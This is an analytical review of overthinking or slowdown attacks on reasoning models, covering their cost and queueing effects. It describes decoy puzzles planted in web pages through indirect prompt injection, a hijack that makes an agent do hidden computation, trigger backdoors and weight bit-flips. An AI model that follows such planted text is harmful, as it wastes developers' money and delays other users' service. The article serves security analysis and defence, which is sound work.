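# Overthinking attacks: how prompts can lengthen a model's chain of thought without changing its answer

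## Reasoning tokens, who pays for them, and what an overthinking attack is

An overthinking attack is an input written to make a reasoning model produce far more intermediate text than the question needs. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. A longer chain therefore costs more and takes longer, even when the answer is the same. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OVERTHINK*, released an early version of their attack in February 2025, and other groups soon followed with their own methods. Some papers call overthinking attacks "slowdown attacks".

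### From question to answer

Kumar and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a function of two inputs, the user's question (q) and any outside material the application supplies with it (z), such as a web page, an email or a file from a code repository. The model generates reasoning tokens and then an answer (y), one token at a time. Tags in the text usually mark where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.

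Writing out its reasoning before answering helps a model on hard problems because it can put more computation into them. The model can also flag a mistake in its reasoning and return to the last correct step. The length of the chain isn't fixed in advance. It varies between inputs and can vary between runs on the same input. Kumar and colleagues attribute this variation to how difficult the task appears to the model and how confident the model is in its response.

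How hard a problem seems to a person is a poor guide to how many reasoning tokens a model will use on it. Kumar and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens that three models (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and DeepSeek's R1) used on several kinds of problem. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 tokens on average, while a simple Sudoku took 21,080. The counts also differ between models. Questions from SimpleBench, a set of everyday puzzles, took o1-mini 800 tokens and R1 3,646. All three models are old by now, and current ones shouldn't be expected to produce the same counts, but the mismatch explains why an attacker would look for tasks that make a model reason at length, even if people find them easy.

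Overthinking is reasoning that runs much longer than the question needs, whether or not someone caused it on purpose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that even without an attacker, reasoning models may write long, repetitive chains of thought for a sum like 2 + 3.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. The text could distract users, and a competitor could train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. Two requests can therefore return the same sentence at very different costs without the reader being able to tell. A developer may see the number of tokens on the bill but not what the model used them for.

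### Who pays

Most companies that build an application on a reasoning model call the model through a provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider charges them by the token. Reasoning tokens count as output, which generally costs more than input. GPT-5.5 Pro, among the most expensive models on sale, costs $270 per million output tokens, according to Kumar and colleagues. Most users of the application pay a flat subscription or nothing, so if a question that normally takes a few hundred reasoning tokens takes twenty thousand, the developer pays for the extra tokens.

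When the provider runs the application itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it covers the extra computation out of the same subscription fees. On a metered API, the provider charges for the extra tokens and loses out only if its capacity runs short. So the party that can read the chain and notice something odd is not always the party that pays for it.

A long generation also delays other customers, because it occupies hardware that serves many requests at once and the requests behind it start later. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that requests on a server share its scheduler and memory, so one customer's request can slow another's. Denial of service occurs when an attacker uses up enough capacity that the system delays or refuses legitimate requests. A longer chain alone is not enough to cause this. Gu and colleagues say the outcome depends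 on how much slack the system has, whether existing caps and timeouts cut the chain short, and whether delays pile up in a queue.

Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of DeepSeek-R1 as a case in which reasoning overwhelmed a service without an attack. By their account, the model drew heavy traffic, its chains of thought used more computation than expected, and the service faltered. Their evidence is a post on the social feed of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which is a weak source. We also can't tell from the episode how much of the trouble came from long chains and how much from heavy traffic.

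Providers and developers can reduce the loss with a reasoning budget, which is a cap or effort setting that restricts how many reasoning tokens the model may use. But Kumar and colleagues point out that a request that reaches an output limit may come back incomplete or empty, and somebody still pays for it.

### The two conditions

Kumar and colleagues write R(q, z) for the number of reasoning tokens that the model produces on question q with outside material z. The attacker leaves the question alone and replaces z with an altered version, z\*. The answer the model then gives is y\*. The attack has to satisfy two conditions:

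R(q, z\*) ≫ R(q, z)

y\* ≈ y

The chain of thought must become much longer, while the answer must stay close to what it would have been and show no sign that z was changed. The amplification factor is the ratio of R(q, z\*) to R(q, z).

Suppose a user asks an assistant what year a certain bridge opened. The assistant fetches a web page, and the model writes 500 reasoning tokens before giving the year. Now suppose someone has added a Sudoku to the page, with wording that leads the model to solve it. If the Sudoku takes 20,588 tokens, the average Kumar and colleagues counted for o1, the chain grows to 21,088 tokens, an amplification factor of about 42. The user still gets the same answer. A puzzle used this way is called a decoy problem. It is harmless in itself but takes a lot of work to solve, and the solution is of no use to the user.

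The factor depends heavily on the question. If the user had asked a question that already needed 5,000 reasoning tokens, the same Sudoku would have wasted just as many tokens but given a factor of about 5. The 46-fold increase that Kumar and colleagues report on one set of questions partly reflects how little reasoning those questions needed without the attack.

The sign ≈ covers two different requirements. Answer preservation means that the model's final answer under attack matches the one it gives without the attack, even if that answer is wrong. Contextual correctness scores whether the visible answer keeps to the user's question and shows no trace of the attack. A response that gives the correct year and then a completed Sudoku grid preserves the answer but fails on contextual correctness, and any user would notice the grid.

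Kumar and colleagues also state the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. In slightly tidied notation, the attacker looks for

z\* = argmax over z̃ of E[ R(q, z̃) | y\* ≈ y ]

where z̃ ranges over the altered versions of z that keep the answer close to the original. The E stands for an average, which the formula needs because the chain's length varies from run to run. The bar means that the average takes in only those runs in which the answer survives. Read literally, this would let in a page that spoils the answer nine times out of ten, provided the tenth chain is very long. The restriction on z̃ must rule that out, but the definition sets no rate at which the answer has to survive. An amplification factor therefore tells a reader little without the share of answers that survived alongside it.

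Some attacks that lengthen reasoning fail to preserve the answer, and some don't try to. Kumar and colleagues compare their method with five others and credit only one of the five with preserving accuracy. They are grading their competitors, so the exact count deserves some caution, but the comparison does show that researchers use similar names for attacks that preserve the answer and attacks that make it wrong.

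### Who could mount such an attack, and why

In the simplest case, the attacker is the user, who writes the whole prompt. This attacker usually has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs but see only outputs and token counts. A customer who pays by the token would mostly be raising their own bill. The attack makes more sense on a free tier, on a flat subscription, or with stolen credentials, and the motive would be to run up a company's costs or slow its service for others. There is no separate user to deceive, so keeping the answer nearly the same (y\* ≈ y) matters much less, except to avoid standing out in the provider's monitoring.

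Kumar and colleagues consider a different attacker, a third party who controls something the application reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page, a shared document, an image, or a file in a code repository. Placing instructions in such material is called indirect prompt injection. Most work on it concerns attackers who want to change what the model outputs or does, but this attacker wants the output to stay the same, because a user who gets a good answer has no reason to look at the source. The third party pays nothing per request, and one altered page adds to the bill each time an application fetches it. If the attacker cannot query the target model, Kumar and colleagues assume the attacker can test candidate texts on a substitute. The attack then relies on transfer, the tendency of an input tuned on one model to work on another.

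Such a person might be a competitor of the company that runs the application, or someone who wants to make it slow and unreliable. An attacker might also want free computation. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack called LeechHijack, which adds work to the reasoning loop of an agent (a model that can call tools and act over several steps). The agent then does computation the attacker has chosen while its outputs look normal.

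An attacker may also have the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. With this white-box access, the attacker can calculate which changes to an input lengthen the chain of thought, then try the altered input on closed models in the hope that it works there too. The attacker can also tamper with the model. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that train a hidden trigger into a reasoning model, which then reasons at length whenever the trigger appears, and one called BitHydra that flips individual bits of the stored weights. Whoever downloads and hosts a tampered model pays for its long chains. The attacker could want to harm the host, and a reseller who charges customers for hidden tokens could tamper with a model to make money, though that last motive is an inference from how billing works.

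### Older attacks on computation

The idea of wasting a machine's time with a small input is much older than language models. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends more traffic than the target can handle. In an algorithmic complexity attack, the attacker sends a small input chosen to make the target's own procedure run at its slowest. A hash table, for example, finds items quickly because it spreads them over many slots. An attacker who picks items that all fall into one slot forces the program to search a growing pile each time. Gu and colleagues regard attacks on the running time of neural networks as the same kind of attack, and Kumar and colleagues cite algorithmic complexity attacks as their inspiration. Zhang and colleagues trace the neural version back to Sloth, which Hong and colleagues published in 2020 and which pushed networks onto the path that required the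 most computation. Shumailov and colleagues followed in 2021 with sponge examples. Some hardware saves energy by skipping zeros inside a network, and a sponge example is an input that leaves few zeros to skip, so the same network uses far more energy.

Programs that generate text were a simpler target. They produce one token at a time until a special token marks the end, so an attacker who delays that token lengthens the output. Zhang and colleagues credit TranSlowDown (2021) and NMTSloth (2022) with showing this on machine translation, where tiny changes to a sentence could push the translation towards the maximum length. Engorgio (2024) did something similar to large language models with prompts that suppress the end-of-text token. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "unbounded drift": the text stops following the task, often falls into a loop, and no longer ends normally.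 They use "overthinking" for output that stays on the task and stops normally but is much too long. They put Kumar and colleagues' attack under overthinking because the model still finishes the task and answers, though the fit is slightly awkward, since a Sudoku has nothing to do with the user's question.

Older attacks on text generation were easier to notice because the extra text appeared in the answer. A user who asks for a translation and gets thousands of words of repetition knows that something has gone wrong, and a filter can flag it too. Reasoning models produce much of their output where users do not look and often cannot. Gu and colleagues conclude that a check on answer quality may therefore miss an attack that lengthens the reasoning, unless the operator also watches running time or other signs of strain.

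### The category in security guidance

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit body whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as a checklist. OWASP (2026) released the current list for applications built on large language models in August 2026. Attacks on cost and capacity fall under "Unbounded Consumption", which ranks sixth, up from tenth the year before, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti.

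In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* defined the risk as an application letting users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). The entry covered floods of requests, unusually demanding queries, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker exploits pay-per-use pricing to run up a ruinous bill. It also covered copying a model through its API, which has little to do with reasoning length. Its references included sponge examples.

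According to Invicti, the new entry shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. Invicti quotes OWASP's warning that attackers can trigger "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", and lists reasoning models among the factors that multiply the cost of a single input. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight in its ranking to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to a record of 6,639 incidents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes this entry's rise to the practitioners, who now worry more about exhausted resources and budgets, so the higher rank is not evidence that such attacks have become common.

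The recommended controls have also changed. The 2025 entry listed limits on input size, limits on the number of requests, and timeouts, among other measures. According to Invicti, the 2026 entry treats counting requests as insufficient and adds cost controls that track tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that halt an agent. A short web page containing a Sudoku reaches the model as part of one ordinary request, so limits on input size or requests per minute would not stop it. A timeout or a token cap would at least limit its cost.

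## Formal analysis of cost and waiting time

The harm done by a longer chain of thought depends on how fast its cost grows with its length and on how much spare capacity the server had before the attack. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out a cost model for overthinking attacks and tried to derive from it the properties a practical attack must have. They also built an attack by training a language model to write short puzzles that other models reason about at length, but their formal argument can be judged separately.

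### The cost of one request

Liu and colleagues approximate the provider's cost for a request as

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where L_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, L_rp the number of reasoning tokens and L_out the number of tokens in the final answer. The constant κ is the provider's cost per token, including computing time, memory and energy. An attacker writes the prompt and can influence L_rp through it. On hard problems L_rp is usually by far the largest of the three.

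They define a "prompt-induced inference-time denial of service" as an attack that uses crafted prompts to make a reasoning model generate excessively long chains of thought and so exhaust the provider's computing resources. The attacker looks for the prompt x that maximises the expected cost, E[C(x)]. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they don't require the answer to stay the same, because their attacker is a subscriber who writes the whole prompt. They also count an attack as successful once the output is very long relative to the prompt, even if no other customer is delayed or denied service.

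For their proofs they switch to a steeper formula:

C = aL_in + b(L_in·L_gen + L_gen²)

Here L_gen is the total number of generated tokens (reasoning plus answer), and a and b are constants for reading the prompt and for generating text. The squared term arises because the model relates each new token to all earlier tokens. If that term dominated, doubling a long output would quadruple the cost.

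Measurements at short lengths look closer to the simple formula. Yang, Jiao and Xu (2024), in *A Queueing Theoretic Perspective on Low-Latency LLM Inference with Variable Token Length*, ran a small LLaMA-2 model on one Nvidia A100 chip. An output of 512 tokens took 12.63 seconds and one of 1,024 tokens took 23.47, slightly less than double. These timings are weak evidence about chains of 20,000 tokens, where the squared term would matter more. Gu and colleagues expect the cost of each further token to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far, but they note that moving data in and out of memory often dominates. The simple formula is good enough for the examples below, though it may understate the cost of very long chains.

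### Three properties of a practical attack

Liu and colleagues say they prove that any practical attack of this kind needs amplification, stealthiness and optimisability. Their proofs establish less than that.

**Amplification.** They measure amplification as generated tokens divided by prompt tokens, whereas the amplification factor defined earlier compares reasoning under attack with reasoning on the unaltered input. A high ratio can therefore occur without an attack. In their tests, ordinary trivia questions average a ratio of 36 because the questions are so short.

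They conclude that the shortest prompt that works costs the provider the most, but this doesn't follow from their two-step argument. The first step is that, for a prompt of fixed length, a higher ratio means more generated tokens and therefore a higher cost. The second is that a shorter prompt gives a higher ratio if the attack always drives the model to its output limit. The first step doesn't apply when the prompt's length changes. Suppose the provider caps output at 32,000 tokens and the attack always reaches the cap. By their cost formula, leaving out the small cost of reading the prompt, a 1,000-token prompt costs the provider about 3% more than a 100-token one, although its ratio is ten times lower.

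The conclusion does hold if the provider lets the model generate until its context window (the most text it can handle at once) is full, since a shorter prompt then leaves more room for output. But with a window of 128,000 tokens, cutting the prompt from 1,000 tokens to 100 raises the ratio tenfold and the cost by only 0.7%.

Liu and colleagues borrow the amplification ratio from attacks on computer networks, in which a 64-byte query can trigger a 3,000-byte reply. The ratio matters in those attacks because the attacker has limited bandwidth. Subscribers with a message quota and people who plant text on web pages have little reason to keep their inputs short. Liu and colleagues criticise Kumar and colleagues' method in their text for its long inputs, but list it in their summary table as achieving amplification.

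**Stealthiness.** Liu and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. Ordinary pairs of prompts and responses follow one distribution and attacks follow another, and the detector has to decide which one a given pair came from. Liu and colleagues measure the gap between the distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. They prove correctly that when the divergence is small, even the best detector does little better than random guessing.

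They also need the converse, that a large divergence makes detection easy, which is false in general. If one attack prompt in a hundred contains a phrase that no ordinary user ever writes, and the other 99 look exactly like normal traffic, the divergence is infinite because normal traffic never contains that phrase. Yet a detector could catch only that one prompt in a hundred. Stealth surely helps an attacker whose target runs a detector, but they haven't proved that an attack needs a small divergence.

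Liu and colleagues say the responses must also look normal, but the attack is meant to make them abnormally long. A provider that records token counts can see that, so the attack blends in only if enough legitimate users send problems that need equally long chains. Liu and colleagues' test also assumes that attacks make up half the traffic. If attacks are rare, most of the users flagged by a detector with even a low rate of false alarms will be legitimate, which favours the attacker.

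**Optimisability.** An attacker can search for strong prompts by repeatedly changing the wording and measuring the resulting chain. Trials get slower as the prompts get stronger, because the attacker has to wait for each longer chain to finish. Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on their own server, and the time per prompt rose from 23 seconds to 191. They avoid this delay by training a small predictor that estimates the chain's length from the model's internal state before the model generates any text. The predictor takes about 0.2 milliseconds regardless of the chain's length.

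Their calculation correctly shows that a predictor with a fixed running time keeps the search from slowing down, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs one, since an attacker could run many trials in parallel or stop each one at a set length. Their count of trials also leaves out the predictor's accuracy, and a few accurate measurements may be more useful than many poor estimates. They also argue that optimised prompts must beat handwritten ones because an optimiser can search a larger space. A larger space may well contain a better prompt, but a limited search might not find it. In their own results, puzzles that a small language model wrote on request, without any optimisation, drew 13,904 tokens on average, about three-quarters of the 18,759 that their best trained generator achieved.

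### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose an attack lengthens the chain of thought on a short factual question from 150 tokens to 2,940, and the provider charges $10 per million output tokens. The 2,790 extra tokens would cost 2.8 cents per query, or $27,900 per million queries. At the $270 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, they would cost 75 cents per query, or about $753,000 per million queries.

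Under API billing, the developer pays this cost. Under a subscription, the provider bears the loss, which is probably below 2.8 cents per query because the list price presumably includes a margin over the cost of computing. If we take the list price as the cost, a subscriber paying $20 a month would use up the fee with about 720 of these queries, or about 107 with outputs of 18,759 tokens. Liu and colleagues consider the subscription case. Their attacker stays within each account's message quota and opens more accounts to send more queries, paying another fixed fee for each.

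The figure per million queries counts only the queries that the attack reaches. If an application handles a million queries and reads the altered web page for one in 10,000 of them, the developer loses $2.79. Few papers report the attacker's costs. Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-off cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, counting failed attempts, and converting the attacker's and the victim's costs into money before comparing them.

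### What the extra tokens do to a queue

The numbers in this example are invented. A server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and each normal request takes one unit of time. Requests arrive at random, on average one every two units, so the server is busy half the time. An attacker then makes 5% of the requests take 20 units. The average request now takes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 units, and the server is busy 97.5% of the time.

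Yang and colleagues apply a standard formula from queueing theory to language models, and it gives the average wait before service begins:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

In this formula, W is the average wait, λ is the rate at which requests arrive, S is the time needed to serve one, E denotes an average and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. Before the attack, W = (0.5 × 1) / (2 × 0.5) = 0.5 units. Under attack, 5% of requests take 20 times as long, so the average of S² rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 400 = 20.95 and ρ rises to 0.975. The average wait is then W = (0.5 × 20.95) / (2 × 0.025), or about 210 units. If a normal request takes ten seconds, the average wait goes from five seconds to about 35 minutes.

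Part of the increase occurs because the server has almost no spare time left. If every request took 1.95 units, the server would be just as busy and the average wait would be 38 units. The remaining 170 or so units come from the uneven lengths of the requests. The formula squares the service time, so a few very long requests raise the average wait disproportionately.

The wait is very sensitive to the share of requests affected and to how busy the server was before the attack. With 4% of requests affected, the wait is about 35 units, and above roughly 5.3% the queue grows without limit. If the server had been only 30% busy before the attack, affecting 5% of requests would produce a wait of 7.6 units, which is unpleasant but not an outage.

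The figure of 210 is also a long-run average, which a real queue would take a long time to reach, and most users would give up before then. When Yang and colleagues add impatient users to their model, the average wait levels off as the limit on output length rises, because more users leave without an answer.

Limiting output length greatly reduces waiting time. If the server in the example cut every request off at five units, the average wait would fall from 210 to 1.4. Yang and colleagues simulated a service with widely varying output lengths and found that lowering the limit from 3,000 tokens to 1,600 cut the average wait by 59%, to 23 seconds. By their own figures, about 29% of requests in that simulation would have run past 1,600 tokens, although they describe the method as limiting a very small fraction of requests.

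Liu and colleagues simulated a server of the same simple type, in which each request occupies all eight chips until it finishes. When 10% of requests were malicious and output was limited to about 32,000 tokens, the malicious requests took 64% of the computing time, and ordinary requests served per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the rate fell from 9.65 to 6.90. They call this "real-world harm", but operators of large services don't usually run their servers one request at a time.

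### Batching, memory and rate limits

Real servers process requests in batches, and the type of batching affects how much a long chain delays other requests. In the simplest type, the server returns nothing until the longest response in the batch is complete, so one very long chain delays the whole batch. Under continuous batching, the server updates the batch after every token, replacing finished requests with waiting ones, so a long chain occupies only one place in the batch.

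If the server in the example could process 50 requests at once, each as fast as before, and received 50 times as many requests, the attack would still keep it 97.5% busy. But the average wait would be between three and four units instead of 210, according to a standard approximation for queues with many servers. Batching removes most of the waiting behind individual long requests, but it doesn't remove the extra work, and the queue still grows without limit if the load passes 100%.

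*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks which only lengthen the output are "largely ineffective" against modern serving systems because continuous batching shields other users. This is the strongest evidence against treating the single-server example as a forecast. However, the paper also presents an attack that uses prompts with different output lengths to interfere with the scheduler, which decides which requests run. The attack relies on indirect signs of how full the server's memory is. On the serving software vLLM, it lengthened the wait for the first token by a factor of up to 742.

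Memory matters because the server stores intermediate results for every token of every request in progress. Yang and colleagues could fit at most 49 requests of 1,280 tokens each on their chip, or about 63,000 tokens in all. A single chain of 20,000 tokens would take the space of about 16 of those requests, and three such chains would nearly fill the chip. The 50 places in the example therefore become fewer as long chains accumulate, and the scheduler has to hold back new requests or interrupt running ones. Newer chips and models have different limits, so the exact numbers won't apply to them.

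Rate limits restrict how much of this load one customer can create if they count tokens or simultaneous requests, not just requests per minute. An attacker with many accounts can still spread the work out. Rate limits also work poorly against indirect prompt injection, because the long requests come from ordinary users whose assistants read an altered page. A per-user limit would penalise those users for someone else's text. A provider can also add servers when the load rises, which shortens the wait but increases the bill.

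The results depend mainly on how many times longer the chain becomes and what share of requests the attacker reaches, and the formulas cannot supply either number. The queue example assumes values of 20 and 5%, and Liu and colleagues' argument for short prompts assumes an attack that always reaches the output limit. Only experiments can establish whether anyone can write such inputs and whether the model's answers stay the same. The formulas do indicate that those experiments should record the server's load before the attack, the limits in force, and the spread of lengths as well as the average. Gu and colleagues add to this list the delays that other users experience, including those for the slowest 1% of requests, and the number of useful requests completed. Experiments also need a baseline for measuring how much longer the chain becomes, since the length of a model's reasoning varies a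 good deal even without an attack.

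## How reasoning length varies without an attacker

Without an attacker, the length of a chain of thought depends on the question, the model and chance. Some harmless questions produce chains several times longer than necessary, and those questions are a natural starting point for designing an attack.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied maths questions that lack a piece of information needed to solve them. By their definition, the complete question has exactly one valid answer, and removing one premise makes that untrue. They built four sets:

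- 50 formulas containing variables that have no value
- 300 elementary-school problems whose final questions they had swapped, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils
- 582 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with one number deleted from each
- 58 competition problems from a set called MATH, with one premise removed by hand

Only the GSM8K and MATH questions have an intact version. The table gives average response lengths on GSM8K in tokens, counting the reasoning and the final answer. The abstention rate is the share of responses to the damaged questions that point out the gap and either decline to answer or ask for the missing information. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, is included for comparison.

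| Model | Intact question | Premise missing | Ratio | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 1.7 | 40.0% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |

On the harder MATH questions, DeepSeek-R1's responses grew from 3,200 tokens to 7,268, but o1-mini's grew only from 1,913 to 2,193. Fan and colleagues list identical lengths on the intact questions for s1.1 and QwQ-32B in both sets. That looks like a copying error, so the ratios for those two models are unreliable.

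Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models lack the critical thinking to reject a bad question. Their figures support this for DeepSeek-R1 but not for o1, which abstained more often than GPT-4o on both GSM8K and MATH while writing much longer responses. Their reading of the chains explains the length better. The models' reasoning often mentioned the missing premise early on, then kept returning to the question and guessing what the user had meant. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

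A damaged question has no correct answer, so these experiments can't test whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning gets longer. That wouldn't matter to an attacker who writes the whole prompt, and one attack covered later uses a genetic search to break premises on purpose.

The weakness persists in some newer models. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models that they ran themselves, including Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on missing-premise questions. Each of the five looped on some of the questions, repeating near-identical text until it reached its output limit. In those runs, the repetition began after about 4,450 tokens on average. The researchers describe spontaneous loops as relatively rare.

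### Questions that tempt a model to reason

A model can also produce a long chain of thought when a question looks more complicated than it is. *DNR Bench* ("Don't Reason"; Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 such prompts. Some refer to documents that don't exist, some contain contradictory arithmetic, and some bury a simple question under irrelevant detail. The largest group, 50 prompts, asks for facts that nobody could work out from the text.

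Bamgbose and colleagues ran the prompts on eight models. The reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Adding instructions, such as to abstain from unanswerable questions, reduced this to between 2 and 20 times as many.

In one contradictory prompt, a cook has 200 mL of milk, uses 60% in the batter and splits the rest equally between frosting and glaze, yet the frosting takes 70 mL. An equal split of the remaining 80 mL would give 40 mL each. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs noted the inconsistency early but continued for more than 29,000 tokens. When instructed to avoid such traps, it gave the correct response within 2,760 tokens. A smaller model from the same family repeated one block of text 120 times while trying to work out the colour of some stage curtains.

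The figure of 70 compares different models on the same prompt, so it is not an amplification factor. The prompts also aren't a sample of ordinary use. The researchers wrote the first ones by hand, tested them on several models to see which caused failures or long responses, and had GPT-4o write more in the same style. The questions were harder for people than the benchmark's name suggests. When the researchers gave 25 of them to colleagues, the average accuracy was 82%.

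The accuracy scores exaggerate the damage to answers because the main comparison allows only 1,000 tokens, which penalizes any model that reaches the right answer later. Without that limit, and with instructions, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average. The extra reasoning on these prompts was therefore often wasteful without preventing a correct answer.

### Which puzzles take the most tokens

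Well-formed problems also differ greatly in how much reasoning they produce, as the Sudoku and olympiad counts from Kumar and colleagues showed. They compared six kinds of problem in all to find good material for their attack. These are the averages for each model and for all three together.

| Problem type | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20,588 | 25,561 | 17,092 | 21,080 |
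| Markov decision process | 13,331 | 14,400 | 17,067 | 14,932 |
| ARC | 14,170 | 9,978 | 9,452 | 11,200 |
| IMO 2024 | 6,259 | 7,916 | 12,595 | 8,923 |
| SimpleBench | 1,645 | 800 | 3,646 | 2,030 |
| Quantum questions | 550 | 883 | 2,959 | 1,464 |

A Markov decision process describes a set of situations, the moves available in each, and the rewards that follow. Solving one means working out how much reward to expect from each situation, usually by repeating the same simple calculations many times. In ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

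Kumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning length depends on how many small steps a model can check. In a Sudoku, each entry either breaks a rule or doesn't, so the model can find a mistake, go back and try another entry. On an olympiad problem, it may have no way to tell whether a step is right, so it has little reason to go back. If so, making a problem harder for people would lengthen the chain only up to a point.

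The hypothesis is plausible, but it came from the counts, so they can't be used to test it. The six kinds of problem differ in many other ways, including how much writing a complete solution takes. A proper test would vary the number of checkable steps while keeping the problems otherwise as similar as possible. Checkable steps also aren't necessary for a long chain, since chains still grow several times longer on missing-premise questions, which give the model nothing to verify.

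Difficulty does matter in other comparisons. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, average token use, counting both prompt and output, rose roughly exponentially with a fitted measure of each question's difficulty. Models and people also seem to match more closely in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which covers inferring the best explanation from evidence. How hard people find a problem may therefore predict reasoning length fairly well among similar problems, but poorly across different kinds, such as a Sudoku and an olympiad proof.

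Length also varies by model. In the pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which used a graduate economics exam, Claude Opus models averaged about 700 tokens per answer and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent more than 10,000. Companies split text into tokens differently, but that explains little of the gap. *OckBench* (2025) counted the same text with several companies' methods and found differences of at most 10%. The same number of extra tokens therefore gives a larger amplification factor on a terse model, just as it does on an easy question.

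### Running the same prompt again

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt can follow different lines of reasoning. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that commercial providers also seldom guarantee repeatable output. Its results for several models and reasoning methods, each run 30 times, overlapped so much that comparing single runs could reverse a ranking.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) measured the cost of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with five calls per problem. Each problem's prompt and the prices stayed the same, so differences in cost between calls on the same problem mostly reflect output length. At the default effort setting, the median call cost 4.1 cents, one in 20 cost more than 24 cents, and the most expensive cost 53 cents, 13 times the median. These figures combine differences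 between problems with differences between repeated calls on the same problem. Moon cites Chen and colleagues' finding that the cost of a single fixed query also varies substantially.

In the same session, Moon made another 150 calls on the same problems with the effort explicitly set to "high". Anthropic's documentation says this is already the default, so the two sets of calls should have cost about the same. The explicit setting cost 15% more on average, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents per call. Perhaps the two settings aren't equivalent in practice. The order of the calls may also have mattered, because Moon always queued the explicit setting first. Since this gap appeared without any change to the questions, a reported attack factor of 1.1 or 1.2 needs strong evidence that the attack caused it.

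Repeating each prompt reduces the noise, but slowly. *Thinking effort aligns* includes a calculation of how many runs give a stable average for one question:

k = (σ / θ)²

Here k is the number of runs, σ is the typical spread between runs on a logarithmic scale, and θ is the error the researcher will accept. Halving the acceptable error takes four times as many runs. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At lower temperatures, the models needed between 5 and 18 runs, but at a temperature of 2.0, two of them needed far more runs than the researchers had.

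A few enormous outputs can also distort an average. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning switched off produced 870,000 tokens on a benchmark where the reasoning version produced 48,000. The researchers excluded the pair because they suspected a malfunction, such as an endless loop. In an attack experiment, the same difference would look like an 18-fold amplification.

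Answers also vary between runs. In *Wrong and More Confident*, reasoning models sometimes changed their final answer when the researcher repeated a task. If a model's answer changes on 10% of repeats without an attack, an attack that leaves 90% of answers unchanged may have caused none of the changes.

Noise is especially misleading when someone searches for the longest chain. Suppose a model's token counts on one prompt follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of runs between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. These numbers are invented, but the spread is moderate. The longest of 20 runs would then typically be about 2.5 times the median. An attacker who tried 20 useless rewordings once each and kept the one that produced the longest chain would appear to have found an amplification factor of about 2.5. Rerunning the chosen wording several times would expose the mistake.

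### Edits to the chain of thought

Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a small change early in a chain can alter what follows. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open-weight models, using 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all the models could solve. They cut each chain at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. Each model then continued from its own edited chain eight times. They compared the resulting length with the original chain's length, excluding the text they had inserted.

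Replacing a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened the chain in every model, by between 53% and 665%, with the largest increase in the smallest model. Adding a false mathematical statement lengthened it by between 11% and 66% in eight of the nine models, and by 392% in Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But Phi's chains also grew by 404% after the mildest edit, a single correct step written by another model. That edit changed the length by less than 14% in the other eight models, so something other than the content of the edits must explain most of Phi's increase.

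After most edits, the models still reached the correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Reasoning length can therefore change while the answer stays correct, as an overthinking attack requires.

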